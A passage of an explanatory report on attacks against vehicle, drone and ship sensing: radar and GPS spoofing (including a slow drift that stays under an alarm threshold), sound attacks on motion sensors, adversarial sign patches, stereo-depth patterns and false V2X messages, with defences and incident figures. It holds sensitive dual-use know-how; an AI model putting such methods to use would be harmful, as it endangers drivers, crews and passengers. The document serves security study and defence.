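Suppose the radar's transmitted frequency rises by 20 megahertz per microsecond. An echo from an object 30 metres away takes 0.2 microseconds to return, so its frequency differs by 4 megahertz from the signal being sent when it arrives. A false echo with a difference of 2 megahertz would appear as an object 15 metres away. The radar also compares echoes from successive chirps to measure how fast an object is approaching.

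Radar is vulnerable to false echoes for much the same reason as lidar. Ordinary radar chirps contain nothing secret, so a copy that arrives at the right moment looks like a reflection. In 2024, researchers at Duke University showed that an attacker could add, hide or shift objects in a radar's output without knowing the radar's settings in advance.

A false radar signal weakens less with distance than a real echo, which helps the attacker. The radar's own signal spreads out on the way to an object and again on the way back, so the echo's power falls with the fourth power of the distance, while the attacker's signal travels only one way and falls with the square. Doubling the distance makes the real echo 16 times weaker but the false signal only 4 times weaker. Radar beams are also wide, which makes them easier to aim than a laser.

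Direction is harder to fake because the radar works it out from the angle at which the signal arrives. A single transmitter beside the road therefore normally creates a ghost in the direction of the roadside. Placing a ghost in the car's own lane requires a transmitter in that lane or a more elaborate set of antennas. The attacker also has to keep the ghost's distance and speed consistent with each other. An object approaching at 10 metres per second should be 1 metre closer after a tenth of a second, and tracking software can reject one that isn't.

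The main hardware defence is to vary the radar's chirps unpredictably. If the attacker's signal rises in frequency at the wrong rate, the difference between its frequency and the radar's keeps changing, and the false echo spreads over many distances instead of forming one object. Enough of this noise can still hide weak echoes, such as a pedestrian's, so the defence can turn spoofing into jamming. That is an improvement because a radar can detect the rise in background noise and alert the car's other systems.

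### Motion sensors

An inertial measurement unit (IMU) contains accelerometers and gyroscopes, usually with tiny moving parts on a chip. An accelerometer measures how far a small weight on springs lags behind when the chip speeds up. A gyroscope keeps a weight vibrating and measures how rotation pushes it sideways. Neither needs a signal from outside, so they are useful when a satellite signal fails. But their readings are reliable only if nothing but the machine's own motion disturbs the weights.

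Sound can also move the tiny weight on a spring inside a motion sensor. Such a weight has a resonant frequency, at which small pushes build up into large movements, as with a child on a swing. In 2015 researchers at KAIST, a South Korean university, played sound at 15 models of gyroscope and found that 7 responded. One of two drones carrying susceptible models lost control and crashed. In 2017 a University of Michigan team used sound to bias the readings of 15 of the 20 accelerometer models it tested.

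A fast vibration should average out to zero, but the chip's sampling can make it look like steady movement. Suppose a sensor takes 1,000 readings per second while the weight vibrates 1,001 times per second. Each reading falls at a slightly later point in the vibration's cycle, so the readings rise and fall once per second. The flight software then registers a slow rocking motion and corrects for it. Drones are especially vulnerable because their innermost control loop acts directly on IMU readings.

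Range is the main limit. In open air, sound drops by 20 × log₁₀(r) decibels between 1 metre and r metres from the source. The KAIST researchers estimated that a source producing 140 decibels at 1 metre, loud enough to damage hearing at once, could affect a vulnerable drone up to about 40 metres away, where the level has fallen by 32 decibels to 108. The attacker doesn't need to aim very precisely because sound spreads widely, but a drone's casing or a car's body absorbs some of the sound. The attacker also needs to know how the particular sensor responds, which varies between models and even between individual chips.

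Electromagnetic fields can corrupt motion readings without moving the weight inside the sensor. They induce false voltages in the wiring between the IMU and the flight computer, so the computer receives wrong readings even though the sensor measures correctly. In 2023, another KAIST team used this method to make hovering drones crash.

A maker can protect an IMU from sound by mounting it in damping material and adding a filter that removes fast vibrations before the chip samples them. Filtering in software after sampling doesn't work, because the vibrations then look like real, slow motion. Sampling at irregular intervals also helps, because it scatters the false motion into noise. Two different IMU models give better protection than two identical ones, whose internal weights resonate at similar frequencies. Shielding and error checks on the data help against electromagnetic fields.

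### Satellite positioning

A satellite receiver also measures delays, but its signals travel only one way, from satellite to receiver. Each satellite broadcasts the time and its position from an altitude of roughly 20,000 kilometres. The receiver multiplies the travel time by the speed of light to get the distance. It needs at least four satellites to work out its position in three dimensions and correct the slight error in its own clock. An error of one microsecond in a satellite's delay changes the calculated distance to that satellite by about 300 metres.

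Satellite positioning signals are weaker than the background noise when they reach the ground, and a receiver can find them only because it has the code they carry. For civilian GPS this code is public, and the original signal has no digital signature, so anyone can generate a copy. A modest transmitter nearby can easily overpower a satellite's signal. To change the position the receiver calculates, an attacker has to delay the satellites' signals by different amounts, because an equal delay only makes the receiver's clock wrong.

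Newer satellites also broadcast newer signals, but many receivers can't use them. In the Radionavigation Laboratory's *Hundreds of Ships in Middle East Struggle Against GNSS Interference* (2026), Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas says that no aircraft flying today has a built-in GPS receiver that can use anything except the original civilian signal. Many ships have the same limitation. If a receiver uses several frequencies and satellite systems, an attacker has to fake all of them consistently.

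Another hardware defence relies on the fact that a single spoofer or jammer transmits from one place, while real satellite signals arrive from all over the sky. With an array of several small antennas, a receiver can compare how a signal reaches each one and suppress whatever comes from the suspicious direction. Such arrays are common on military equipment but still large and expensive for a small drone.

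### How a false position can drift unnoticed

Many navigation systems raise an alarm when a satellite position suddenly jumps. An attacker can avoid the alarm by first broadcasting the true position and then shifting it slowly.

Consider a simple filter for a parked car. At each update it compares the satellite position with its own estimate and corrects 20% of the discrepancy. It raises an alarm if the discrepancy exceeds 1 metre. The false position starts at the true one and moves 0.1 metres further away with each update. If d is the discrepancy at one update, 80% of it remains after the correction and the attacker adds another 0.1 metres:

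next d = 0.8 × d + 0.1

The discrepancy grows from 0.1 to 0.18 and then 0.244 metres, in ever smaller steps, and levels off at 0.5 metres, where d = 0.8 × d + 0.1, so the alarm never sounds. The estimate follows the false position, and after 100 updates it is about 9.5 metres from the car's real location. A sudden jump of 9.5 metres would have set off the alarm immediately.

In this filter, the discrepancy always settles at the shift per update divided by the fraction of the discrepancy that the filter corrects each time. The 1-metre alarm therefore catches only shifts of more than 0.2 metres per update. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 metres would catch this attacker, but ordinary satellite errors often exceed that and would constantly set off the alarm. A slower attacker could also stay below the new threshold.

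The alarm fails because it compares the satellite position with an estimate that the same false positions have already shifted. The false positions do not affect an independent sensor. If lidar matched against a map still places the car in its parking space, the gap between the lidar and satellite positions grows with every update and exceeds 1 metre after about 15 updates. Dead reckoning that is regularly corrected with satellite positions is not independent and will drift with them. Without those corrections, it accumulates its own errors, which can mask a very slow attack.

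In 2013, Humphreys and his students used false GPS signals to steer a yacht gradually off course in the Mediterranean, with the owner's permission. The yacht's navigation equipment raised no alarm.

### Signed satellite messages

The message authentication codes on a car's CAN bus rely on a secret key shared by sender and receiver. Satellite navigation can't use them in the same way, because somebody would extract the key from one of the billions of receivers and could then forge messages for all the others.

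Galileo, the European satellite positioning system, solves this by delaying the release of its keys. In its authentication service, which opened to the public in July 2025, a satellite sends its data with a code computed from a secret key. About half a minute later it publishes the key, and the receiver uses it to check the code. A forger also learns the key at that moment, but by then receivers no longer accept messages that use it. The receiver verifies the key itself through a mathematical link to earlier keys and ultimately to a digital signature. It also needs a roughly correct clock from another source, since someone who could set its clock back could pass off old keys as current.

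Galileo's authentication service verifies the content of a satellite's message but not the signal's arrival time, which the receiver uses to calculate its position. An attacker can therefore record genuine signals and rebroadcast them with a delay, and every message will remain valid. This is harder than inventing a signal, especially if the attacker wants to steer the receiver to a chosen place. Protecting the arrival time requires secret elements in the ranging code. Military signals have these, and Europe plans to offer them in another Galileo service. No form of authentication helps against jamming.

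Signed messages are particularly important when the attacker is the owner or driver. Someone with access to the antenna cable can feed a fake signal into it without aiming a transmitter or overpowering the real signal, and an antenna array doesn't protect against this. European rules therefore require the newest truck tachographs to support Galileo's authentication.

### Interference with aircraft, ships and drones

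Attacks on lidar and radar remain largely confined to research, while jamming and spoofing of satellite signals have become routine near wars. GPS signal losses on aircraft rose by 220% between 2021 and 2024, according to data from the airline association IATA cited in AviationPros' *EASA and IATA Publish Comprehensive Plan to Mitigate Risks of GNSS Interference*. Careen's 2026 presentation *Safe Flight Operations in a more fragmented and conflicted world* reports a 60% increase since 2023. Although the periods overlap, the figures suggest that interference is still growing, but more slowly. Both figures come from a flight-data programme with more than 300 contributing operators, according to IATA's *Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference* (2026).

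Signal losses mainly reflect jamming, because a successfully spoofed receiver continues to report a position. EconoTimes' *GPS Interference Raises Civilian Flight Risks as Spectrum Contest Grows* (2026) reports that the UN's aviation agency, ICAO, recorded 25,756 reports of jamming and 10,497 of spoofing between January 2023 and September 2024, or 0.77 incidents per 1,000 flights. Spoofing grew by 375% and jamming by 58%. A working group organised by OPSGROUP, an aviation industry body, estimated that spoofing affected about 41,000 flights in a single month in the summer of 2024. That is several times ICAO's spoofing count for the whole period, so pilots and airlines probably report only a small part of the spoofing that occurs.

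GPS disruptions are no longer rising in Latvia, which borders Russia. The country recorded 26 in its airspace in 2022, 342 in 2023, 820 in 2024 and 1,276 in 2025. In the first ten months of 2026 it recorded 848, 27.7% fewer than in the same period of 2025, according to LETA's *GPS traucējumu skaits Latvijas gaisa telpā desmit mēnešos samazinājies par 27,7%* (2026). Latvia's civil aviation agency says the disruptions don't endanger flights, because aircraft navigate with several systems. Careen makes a similar point and wants governments to keep ground-based radio beacons until something equally robust can replace them.

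A backup helps less when its user has little time or can't see the ground. In May 2026 a medical evacuation plane crashed into mountains in New Mexico at night after a military jamming exercise knocked out its GPS, according to Iowa Public Radio's *How GPS jamming and drones are creating new threats for civilian aviation* (2026). The timing makes a connection plausible but doesn't prove that the loss of GPS caused the crash.

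At sea, the worst disruption has been around the Persian Gulf. During the fighting between Israel and Iran in June 2025, jamming affected an average of 972 ships a day over four days, according to the ship-tracking company Windward's *Middle East on the Precipice*. Disruption rose again when the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Within days, Lloyd's List counted 655 affected cargo ships and 1,735 events, which typically lasted three to four hours. Inside GNSS's *GNSS Interference Complicates Navigation as Hormuz Shipping Disruption Deepens* reports roughly 1,100 ships. After two weeks the total had reached thousands, according to Scientific American's *Why ships in the Strait of Hormuz can't trust their navigation screens*.

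Many of these ships received false positions rather than just losing the signal, so their tracks appeared to cross airports and a nuclear power plant. Crews can easily spot such errors, but a shift of a few hundred metres in a narrow channel is more dangerous because it looks plausible. A ship also broadcasts its satellite position to other ships, so one false position can mislead several crews. In March 2026 the Joint Maritime Information Center, a naval body that advises shipping, warned that the interference was raising the risk of collisions and told crews to check their navigation systems against each other (JMIC, 2026).

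By August, reports of interference were below their March peak, and missiles and drones were a greater danger to ships than false signals, according to the *Voluntary Reporting Area Overview* (2026) by UKMTO, a British naval office that monitors shipping. But traffic through the strait was also about 90% below its prewar level, which left far fewer ships to report interference. In November, jamming was again affecting up to 1,000 ships a day, and shipping companies were retraining crews in traditional navigation, according to Harding's *Ship captains told to refresh navigation skills as Iran steps up jamming* (2026).

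Drones face the heaviest interference, mostly in Ukraine, but figures for them are poor. In 2023 the British defence institute RUSI estimated that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month from all causes, many of them to electronic warfare. Much of the jamming targets a drone's radio link to its pilot, not its satellite receiver. Ukraine's air force gives a single number for the Russian drones it shot down and those it disrupted electronically. The problem is serious enough that both sides have turned to drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which is immune to jamming, and to cameras that compare the ground with stored images.

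Nearly all of this interference comes from armed forces, and most of the ships and airliners it affects are not the intended targets. Individuals can cause similar side effects on a smaller scale. In 2012 a driver in New Jersey used a jammer to stop his employer from tracking a company truck and unintentionally interfered with a satellite-based landing system under test at Newark airport. The US communications regulator proposed a fine of almost $32,000.

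## Altered signs and objects, and whether they change how a vehicle drives

A camera pointed at a stop sign with stickers on it records what is there, unlike a lidar receiver flooded with false pulses. The error arises when a neural network interprets the image. Researchers have used printed patterns, light and shaped objects to make such networks miss signs, pedestrians and cars, or detect ones that don't exist. Far fewer studies have examined whether the vehicle then drives differently.

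### How a pattern misleads a detector

A detector uses the brightness of an image's pixels to compute a score for each type of object. It reports a stop sign if the "stop sign" score exceeds a threshold. Small changes to many pixels can shift the score a lot if they all push it in the same direction.

Suppose a very simple detector multiplies each of 10,000 pixel values by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01 and adds up the results to get a score. Someone who knows the weights can change every pixel by 0.02 in whichever direction lowers the score, for a total drop of 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 2. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically shift the score by only about 0.02. Real networks are much more complicated, but they often respond to small changes in a similar way, which is why a calculated pattern can mislead a detector when ordinary dirt on a sign rarely does.

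An attacker on the street has to change something the camera will record, because they can't edit individual pixels. Researchers usually limit the change to a patch and make it much stronger than a pixel edit, often strong enough for people to notice. A pattern that lowers the detector's score for a real object can hide it, and one that raises the score can make the detector report an object that isn't there.

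*Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) describes many variations. In one experiment, sunlight reflected from a mirror onto a 30 km/h sign made a network read it as 80 km/h. Another team used patches that look harmless by day and mislead the network only when headlights shine on them. Posters on the road surface have made detectors report obstacles, and patterns resembling dirt have made a lane-keeping system steer left. The shape of 3D-printed polyhedrons has also made a lidar detector classify them as vehicles.

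Distance weakens these patterns because the camera records less detail. With a typical camera, a stop sign 75 centimetres wide might fill 75 pixels at 10 metres but only 15 at 50 metres. A detail 2 centimetres wide shrinks from 2 pixels to less than half a pixel and blurs into its surroundings. A slanted view also distorts the pattern, and sun or shade changes its colours and contrast. Researchers therefore calculate patterns that work across many simulated distances, angles and lighting conditions. Zhang and colleagues conclude that such patterns make attacks on moving vehicles possible but still difficult.

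The attacker also needs to know the network. Many studies assume full access to it, known as white-box access, but carmakers keep their networks secret. An attacker would normally have to calculate the pattern on a public network and hope it also works on the car's. The pattern sometimes transfers because networks trained for the same task can share weaknesses.

### Patterns that distort distance

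Some vehicles and robots use two cameras side by side to measure distance. The software finds the same point in both images and measures how far it has shifted from one to the other:

distance = (focal length × spacing between the cameras) / shift

With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and cameras 0.3 metres apart, a point 10 metres away shifts by 30 pixels between the two images. If the object has stripes that repeat every 10 pixels, shifts of 20 and 40 pixels match almost equally well. The software may then calculate a distance of 15 or 7.5 metres instead of 10.

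University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (September 2026) described a test of this weakness on a real vehicle. Researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of another vehicle. The perception system placed part of that vehicle closer than it was, by enough to trigger automatic braking. Both conventional algorithms and AI models had the weakness. Regularly spaced objects such as fence bars can cause the same error without any attacker. The team changed the conventional software to recognise repetition and avoid the wrong match, and modified the AI models to respond differently to such patterns.

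A repeated pattern does not always fool the software. *DepthVanish* (2025) reports that when a plain repeated pattern filled only a small patch, the software estimated a true distance of 7 metres as 7.1 metres. The Florida researchers found that a small pattern can work if the attacker places it strategically, so design and position seem to matter more than repetition.

A pattern can also hide an object by making it appear as far away as the background. *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) describes a printed texture that covers an object's surface and works from several viewpoints. The texture caused a full set of driving software to miss obstacles and plan faulty paths. A car that also has radar or lidar gets a separate distance measurement, which a printed pattern barely affects.

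### Tests on four commercial cars

Most experiments with altered signs used public networks instead of the software in cars on sale. For *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), Wang, Xie and colleagues borrowed or rented four recent car models from popular brands. One recognised only stop signs, two only speed limits, and one both, giving five functions to test. The researchers tried three published methods of hiding a sign with stickers, and calculated each pattern on two public networks. They drove past the sign three times for each of the 30 combinations of method, network and function.

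Of the 30 combinations, 28 had no effect. The overall success rate was 6.67%, while the original papers had reported an average of 51.6% for transfers to unfamiliar networks.

| Method | Transfer success in the original paper | Combinations that worked on the cars |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RP₂ | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |

The method with the best published result thus failed on every car. Both successful combinations hid the stop sign from the same car model, and they worked in all three runs. No attack worked against that model's speed-limit recognition.

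The average is therefore a poor measure of the risk to a particular driver. One of the successful patterns on a stop sign might have no effect on most passing cars but prevent every car of one popular model from detecting the sign. Wang and colleagues reported the weakness to the model's manufacturer and did not name the model publicly.

Three runs are too few to rule out an occasional success. An attack that works 30% of the time would still fail three times in a row 34% of the time (0.7³). The 84 failed runs together are stronger evidence. If each of those combinations had a 5% chance of working in each run, and the runs were independent, all 84 would fail only about 1% of the time.

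The low speed of the tests may also have helped the cars recognise the signs. The researchers drove at 5 mph on an empty rooftop car park, so covering the last 50 metres to the sign took about 22 seconds. At 35 mph it takes about 3 seconds, so hiding a sign from a car could be easier on a real road.

The researchers counted an attack as successful if the car failed to display the sign to the driver. They did not test whether a car would drive through a junction by itself. Even without an attacker, a car may recognise a sign and still not obey it. *Tesla's Supervised Self-Driving System Often Misreads Speed Limits, Belgian Safety Group Finds* (Claims Journal, September 2026) reported on road tests of Tesla's FSD. According to Landymore's *Study Finds that FSD Drives like a Homicidal Maniac Around Cyclists* (2026), the system displayed the wrong limit in 90% of the 30 km/h zones tested. It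 drove on at 50 km/h even though it had read the 30 km/h sign correctly moments earlier.

Researchers testing stickers on those signs need to compare the car's behaviour with and without the alteration, because recording only that the car drove too fast would prove little. Wang and colleagues made this comparison for sign recognition, and the cars recognised every unaltered sign in all three runs.

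### Signs that a car keeps in memory

Wang and colleagues suspected that memory helped the cars resist the attacks. To test this, they showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, removed it, waited up to a minute and then drove past the place where it had been. Three of the four models behaved as if the sign were still there. Ordinary tracking software discards an object after about three seconds, but these cars kept the sign in memory until they passed its position.

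This memory helps when a truck blocks the view of a sign before the car reaches it. It also makes hiding a sign harder, because the attack has to work at every moment when the car could recognise and store the sign. Making the car detect a sign that isn't there becomes easier, because the attack has to work only once.

Suppose the car has n such moments, the attack succeeds at each with probability p, and the moments are independent. The chances of success are then

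hiding a sign: pⁿ

inventing a sign: 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Detection moments (n) | Hiding a sign, p = 0.9 | Inventing a sign, p = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 90% | 10% |
| 2 | 81% | 19% |
| 5 | 59% | 41% |
| 20 | 12% | 88% |

With 20 moments, an attack with a 90% chance of hiding the sign at each moment usually fails, while one with only a 10% chance of creating a false sign at each moment usually succeeds. Wang and colleagues consider at least 2 to 5 moments realistic, because the cars could store a sign within one second and a sign normally stays in view for at least 2 to 5 seconds. If a car could store a sign from a single image and took 20 images a second, it would have 20 moments in one second.

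But those 20 images would not be independent, because they would show almost the same pattern from the same angle in the same light. An attack that works on one would probably work on the next. In the extreme case, an attack works on either all the images or none, so hiding succeeds 90% of the time and inventing 10%, regardless of the number of images. Real cases probably lie between this extreme and the formula, so the formula tends to underestimate how often hiding attacks succeed and overestimate how often inventing ones do.

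The simple formula also assumes that p stays the same as the car approaches. In outdoor measurements with a network that the attacker knew fully, RP₂ hid a stop sign in 56.8% of images on average, but in only 10.0% at distances of 5 to 10 metres. Using a version of the formula that lets p vary with distance, Wang and colleagues calculated a 6.6% chance that RP₂ would hide the sign during the whole approach. SIB hid the sign in 87.1% of images on average, and its calculated chance for the whole approach was 45.1%.

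Part of the result holds even if the attack's success at one moment isn't independent of its success at another. An attacker's chance of hiding a sign at every moment is at most the chance of hiding it at the hardest moment. The chance of making the vehicle detect a nonexistent sign at least once is no lower than the chance at the easiest moment. A hiding attack can therefore have a high average success rate and still nearly always fail on a short stretch of road.

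Memory of signs only partly explains why attacks on real cars failed. The one model without this memory resisted every attack, and two attacks defeated the stop-sign function even though it had one. Differences between the cars' networks and the public ones probably mattered at least as much.

Wang and colleagues did not try to make the commercial cars detect signs that weren't there. For the SIB attack on unfamiliar public neural networks, their formula gives a 64.2% chance of creating a false stop sign and a 12.4% chance of hiding a real one. This gap makes false signs the more important case to test on real cars.

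A car could check signs against a map, but for 12 of the 13 brands that offer sign recognition, the researchers found no evidence that it uses anything besides the camera. A map would help the car reject a fake stop sign on an open road, but would be less useful at roadworks, where real temporary signs may be missing from the map.

When an attack makes a car misread one speed limit as another, its success depends on which reading the car keeps. If the car keeps its first reading, the attack has to work while the sign is still far away. If later readings replace earlier ones, the outcome depends on what the car reads just before it passes the sign.

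### From a false obstacle to the brakes

A false obstacle has to pass through more of the driving software than a false sign on a display. Zhang and colleagues represent its route as a graph in which each link represents the conditions under which one error causes the next. Three properties of an error are especially important: precision, or how accurately the attacker controls it; continuity, or how reliably it lasts from one frame to the next; and closeness, or how near to the vehicle the false or missing object appears.

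The table applies these conditions to the earlier example of a ghost vehicle, which an attacker creates with false lidar pulses at medium range.

| Stage | Condition for the error to continue | What happens to the ghost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detection | The false points resemble a vehicle | Feasible at medium range, but difficult within 5 metres of a newer lidar |
| Sensor fusion | The lidar outweighs the camera, which shows an empty road | The ghost disappears if the camera prevails |
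| Tracking | The ghost appears in several frames and moves | The tracker can fill in occasional gaps |
| Prediction | The track is continuous | The software extends the ghost's path into the car's lane |
| Planning | The predicted conflict is close to the car | The car brakes hard |

In this scheme, an attack that works in fewer than 90% of frames has at most medium continuity, which is enough for tracking but not for prediction. However, software designed to tolerate sensor errors can make the ghost more convincing. The tracker can join the separate detections into one steady track, which can then be used for prediction. Even a distant ghost can then affect the vehicle's driving, because the planner reacts to the ghost's predicted position.

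Other details of real software stop attacks that work on a simplified version. Apollo, the open-source driving software from the Chinese company Baidu, has several ways of predicting movement. Researchers have attacked one of these, a neural network, but Apollo uses it only when an object is close and the road has no clear lane markings. Apollo may also skip prediction for objects that barely move. One published attack depends on small detection errors making a parked car appear to pull out, but according to Zhang and colleagues, Apollo would not predict a path for that car.

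A car that misses a stop sign causes a collision only if someone is crossing its path. It can also be hard to make the error last. In one experiment, it was much harder to keep a prediction wrong for six frames than for one.

The framework can show where an attack is likely to fail, but its low, medium and high ratings don't give the probability of a crash. Zhang and colleagues asked 15 specialists to review graphs of attacks that they had published or knew well. At least 90% rated the graphs correct or largely correct on each point, but only 53% approved of how the framework represents uncertainty.

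### Whether laboratory results overstate the danger

There is good evidence that laboratory results overstate the danger of hiding attacks. These attacks succeeded far less often in tests on commercial cars than in the original papers, and only 4 of the 59 attacks in the survey by Zhang and colleagues had been tested against sensor fusion.

Studies that follow an attack through to a vehicle's failure are also rare. *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues, 2026) narrowed 9,748 search results to 21 papers that examined failures such as crashing, leaving the lane or ignoring a sign. The search was very broad, so this ratio is not a failure rate for attacks. Most of the papers used simulators and assumed the attacker had full knowledge of the network, and only one reported a crash with a pedestrian.

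About half of those papers attacked systems that fuse several types of sensor. This is a much larger share than in the survey by Zhang and colleagues, probably because the two teams selected papers differently. Systems that use sensor fusion can still be attacked, but Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues found that almost every such attack required white-box knowledge of the network. Fusion is therefore still a considerable obstacle for an attacker without that knowledge.

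The opposite concern is that researchers have not tested the most effective attacks. Zhang and colleagues list 12 unexplored ways in which errors could combine or spread, including some that affect several sensors at once. They tried three using recorded drives. In one, a one-second delay in the lidar data made a fusion program miss a vehicle only 10 metres ahead. Because they inserted the errors directly into the data, the tests show that the software is sensitive to such errors but not that an attacker on the road could cause them.

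An attacker may also do better than the average result, because they can choose a place and time that suit the pattern, target a car model known to be vulnerable, and leave an altered sign up until such a car passes.

Tests on real cars support the view that laboratory results overstate how well attacks hide signs. The danger from fake signs and obstacles is more uncertain, and sign memory and tracking are both reasons to think it could be greater. A false obstacle would most likely cause sudden braking, which mainly endangers the vehicles behind.

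Someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign could also remove it, which would affect human drivers too. A pattern added to the sign is harder to discover in one respect, because people still recognise the sign and have less reason to report it.

### End-to-end driving models

The analysis of tracking, prediction and planning doesn't directly apply to end-to-end models, which replace these stages with a single network. Such a model has no separate tracker to filter out brief errors or planner that engineers can inspect. It may learn to tolerate brief errors during training, but engineers can confirm this only by testing the model.

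Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues reviewed 21 papers, seven of which describe attacks on end-to-end models. Five of the seven targeted networks that predict a steering angle, and the attacks typically made the car leave its path. The reviewers consider end-to-end models highly vulnerable because these models act directly on raw sensor data. Seven papers, mostly about steering, are limited evidence for this conclusion, especially for newer models that plan a complete path.

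*Off the Rails* (2026) tested such planners by adding a patch to scenes from recorded drives. The patch raised the share of planned paths with a dangerously short time to collision from 4.9% to 22.8% for a model called DiffusionDrive. The paper used the same patch across many drives, which is more realistic than calculating a new one for each scene. But because the drives were recorded, the model's mistakes did not change the camera images that followed. On a road, the first small swerve might make the patch more effective or move it out of view.

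*AD²* (2026) uses a simulator in which each driving action affects the next camera image, so errors can accumulate. It notes that researchers have done very little testing of this kind on end-to-end models. It also proposes a detector for manipulated camera images that doesn't need access to the driving model's internal data, which would make it easier to add to an existing system.

Other attacks change the image after the camera has recorded it. *UniAda* (2026) describes a single, nearly invisible change that shifts both steering and acceleration in three end-to-end models. It increased the steering error by 2.9 to 8.6 degrees more than the closest earlier method did, depending on the model. An attacker would need to control the camera's data or the software that processes it, so this method suits someone who has broken into the car's systems better than someone who can only alter signs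 or objects.

Researchers are also examining driving models that include a language model. *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (2026) compares how patches affect several designs, and *ReasonBreak* (2026) looks for weaknesses in models that reason about a scene before choosing an action.

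## False messages between vehicles and roadside equipment

Passersby may notice that a stop sign has been altered, but they can't see a false radio message. V2X messages are most useful when they come from a vehicle that the receiving car's sensors can't detect, such as one behind a truck or around a corner, but the car is also least able to check those messages.

A car with V2X broadcasts its position, speed, heading and brake status ten times a second, according to *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* (Medam, 2026). Cars send separate warnings about events such as emergency braking. Roadside units, which are radios installed along the road, broadcast the state and timing of traffic lights, the layout of junctions and warnings about road conditions.

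### What a certificate proves

Two cars that have never communicated share no secret key, so they can't use the authentication codes that protect messages inside a vehicle. Instead, the sender signs each message with a private key and attaches a certificate, in which an authority confirms that the matching public key belongs to an enrolled unit. The receiver checks the certificate, the message's signature and when the message was sent.

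If each car used the same certificate all the time, anyone with a few receivers along the road could track it all day. A car therefore has a long-term certificate, which it shows only to the authority, and a supply of short-lived ones that contain no name or number plate. In the US design, a car typically gets 20 of these for each week and switches between them every few minutes. A receiver can verify that the sender is enrolled, but not that it is the same car that drove past this morning. Certificates also limit what their holders may send, so an ordinary car can't pose as an ambulance and sign a request for a green light.

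A valid signature shows that the sender is allowed to send the message and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the message is true. An owner can send false messages without extracting the private key, because the V2X unit signs whatever position and speed the car supplies. If the owner feeds the car a false satellite signal, the unit signs the false position with a genuine key. Storing the key in a hardware security module doesn't prevent this. The driver in Ponikwar and Hof's example, who sends false hazard warnings to clear a lane, could use an enrolled unit in the same way.

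An honest owner's car can also send false messages if someone nearby spoofs its satellite receiver. From the outside, it looks the same as a car whose owner is sending false messages on purpose.

### False positions and speeds

Receivers can detect some false messages by checking whether a sender's messages are physically possible and agree with each other. For example, if a car reports a position 50 metres from the one it reported a tenth of a second earlier, it would have had to travel at 500 metres per second, so the receiver can discard the second message.

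Researchers often test such checks on VeReMi, a public collection of V2X messages with labels that mark the false ones. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Misbehavior Detection Under Partially Observable V2X Data* (2026) selects five kinds of misbehaviour from it, which differ a lot in how easily a receiver could notice them:

| What the sender does | What can reveal it | When it is hard to notice |
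| --- | --- | --- |
| Repeats one fixed position | The reported speed isn't zero | The sender also reports a speed of zero, like a parked car |
| Adds a fixed offset to its true position | The receiver's own sensors | The sender is out of sight |
| Reports random positions | Impossible jumps between messages | Rarely |
| Reports random speeds | The positions don't match the speed | The false speeds are close to the true one |
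| Sends true values late | The receiver's own sensors | The sender is slow or out of sight |

The fixed offset is probably the most useful of these to an attacker. If a car adds 3.5 metres sideways to every position it reports, it appears to be driving normally in the next lane. Its reported speed, heading and movement all agree, so only an independent observation can reveal the false position. A car behind it might brake for a vehicle that is actually in another lane, or get no warning about one directly ahead.

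The receiving car can compare the reported position with what its camera, radar and lidar detect there. If they have a clear view of an empty road, the message is probably false, but if a truck blocks the view, the car can't tell. A cautious design could warn the driver or slow down gently after an unconfirmed message, and brake hard only when the car's own sensors confirm it. This limits the harm from false messages but also gives up some of the benefit of true warnings from around a corner.

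### Late, repeated and missing messages

Some planned uses of V2X leave very little time to check messages. In a platoon, for example, vehicles drive close together, and the followers use messages from the vehicles ahead to brake at almost the same moment.

Suppose two vehicles travel 12.5 metres apart at 25 metres per second (90 km/h) and brake equally hard. If they start braking at the same moment, the gap stays at 12.5 metres. If the braking message arrives 0.3 seconds late, the follower travels 25 × 0.3 = 7.5 metres before it starts to brake. Both vehicles need the same distance to stop, so the gap shrinks to 5 metres. A delay of 0.5 seconds, or five lost messages in a row, would eliminate the gap.

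Equal braking is a generous assumption. If the leader slows by 6 metres per second every second and the follower by only 5, the leader stops in 52.1 metres and the follower in 62.5. The difference uses up 10.4 metres of the gap. The remaining 2.1 metres allow a delay of about 0.08 seconds, less than the time between two routine messages.

V2X messages need protection against replay, as CAN messages do. The signature covers the time and position, so the receiver can reject a recorded message that is too old or comes from beyond radio range. If the receiver skips these checks, a replayed braking warning could cause needless braking, and a replayed traffic light message could give a car the wrong signal. An enrolled sender can deceive others more easily by putting a fresh time on old data. At 25 metres per second, data that is 0.3 seconds old places the car 7.5 metres behind its true position.

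A jammed V2X receiver can detect the noise but can't recover the other cars' messages. A car that uses V2X only for extra warnings is no worse off than a car without it. A platoon has to increase its gaps, and jamming is most dangerous if it starts just before the leader brakes. If the follower takes 0.6 seconds to detect the braking by radar and respond, it needs a gap of 15 metres. With a gap of only 12.5 metres and both vehicles braking at 6 m/s², it would hit the leader at a relative speed of about 3.6 metres per second, or 13 km/h.

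The effects can also spread to the vehicles behind. In *Conceptualizing and Modeling Communication-Based Cyberattacks on Automated Vehicles*, Li, Liu and Yang (2025) simulated attacks on a circular road against cars with adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead. They varied the share of cars with the system and whether the attacked cars drove next to each other. The six attacks included delayed data and false data that made a car respond to a more distant vehicle instead of the one directly ahead. Electric cars kept steadier speeds and gaps than petrol or diesel cars and recovered faster. The simulation assumed that the corrupted data reached the cruise control, so it can't show how often certificates or the car's own radar would stop such attacks. Li and colleagues also caution that their scenarios may not directly match real attacks.

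### One sender posing as many

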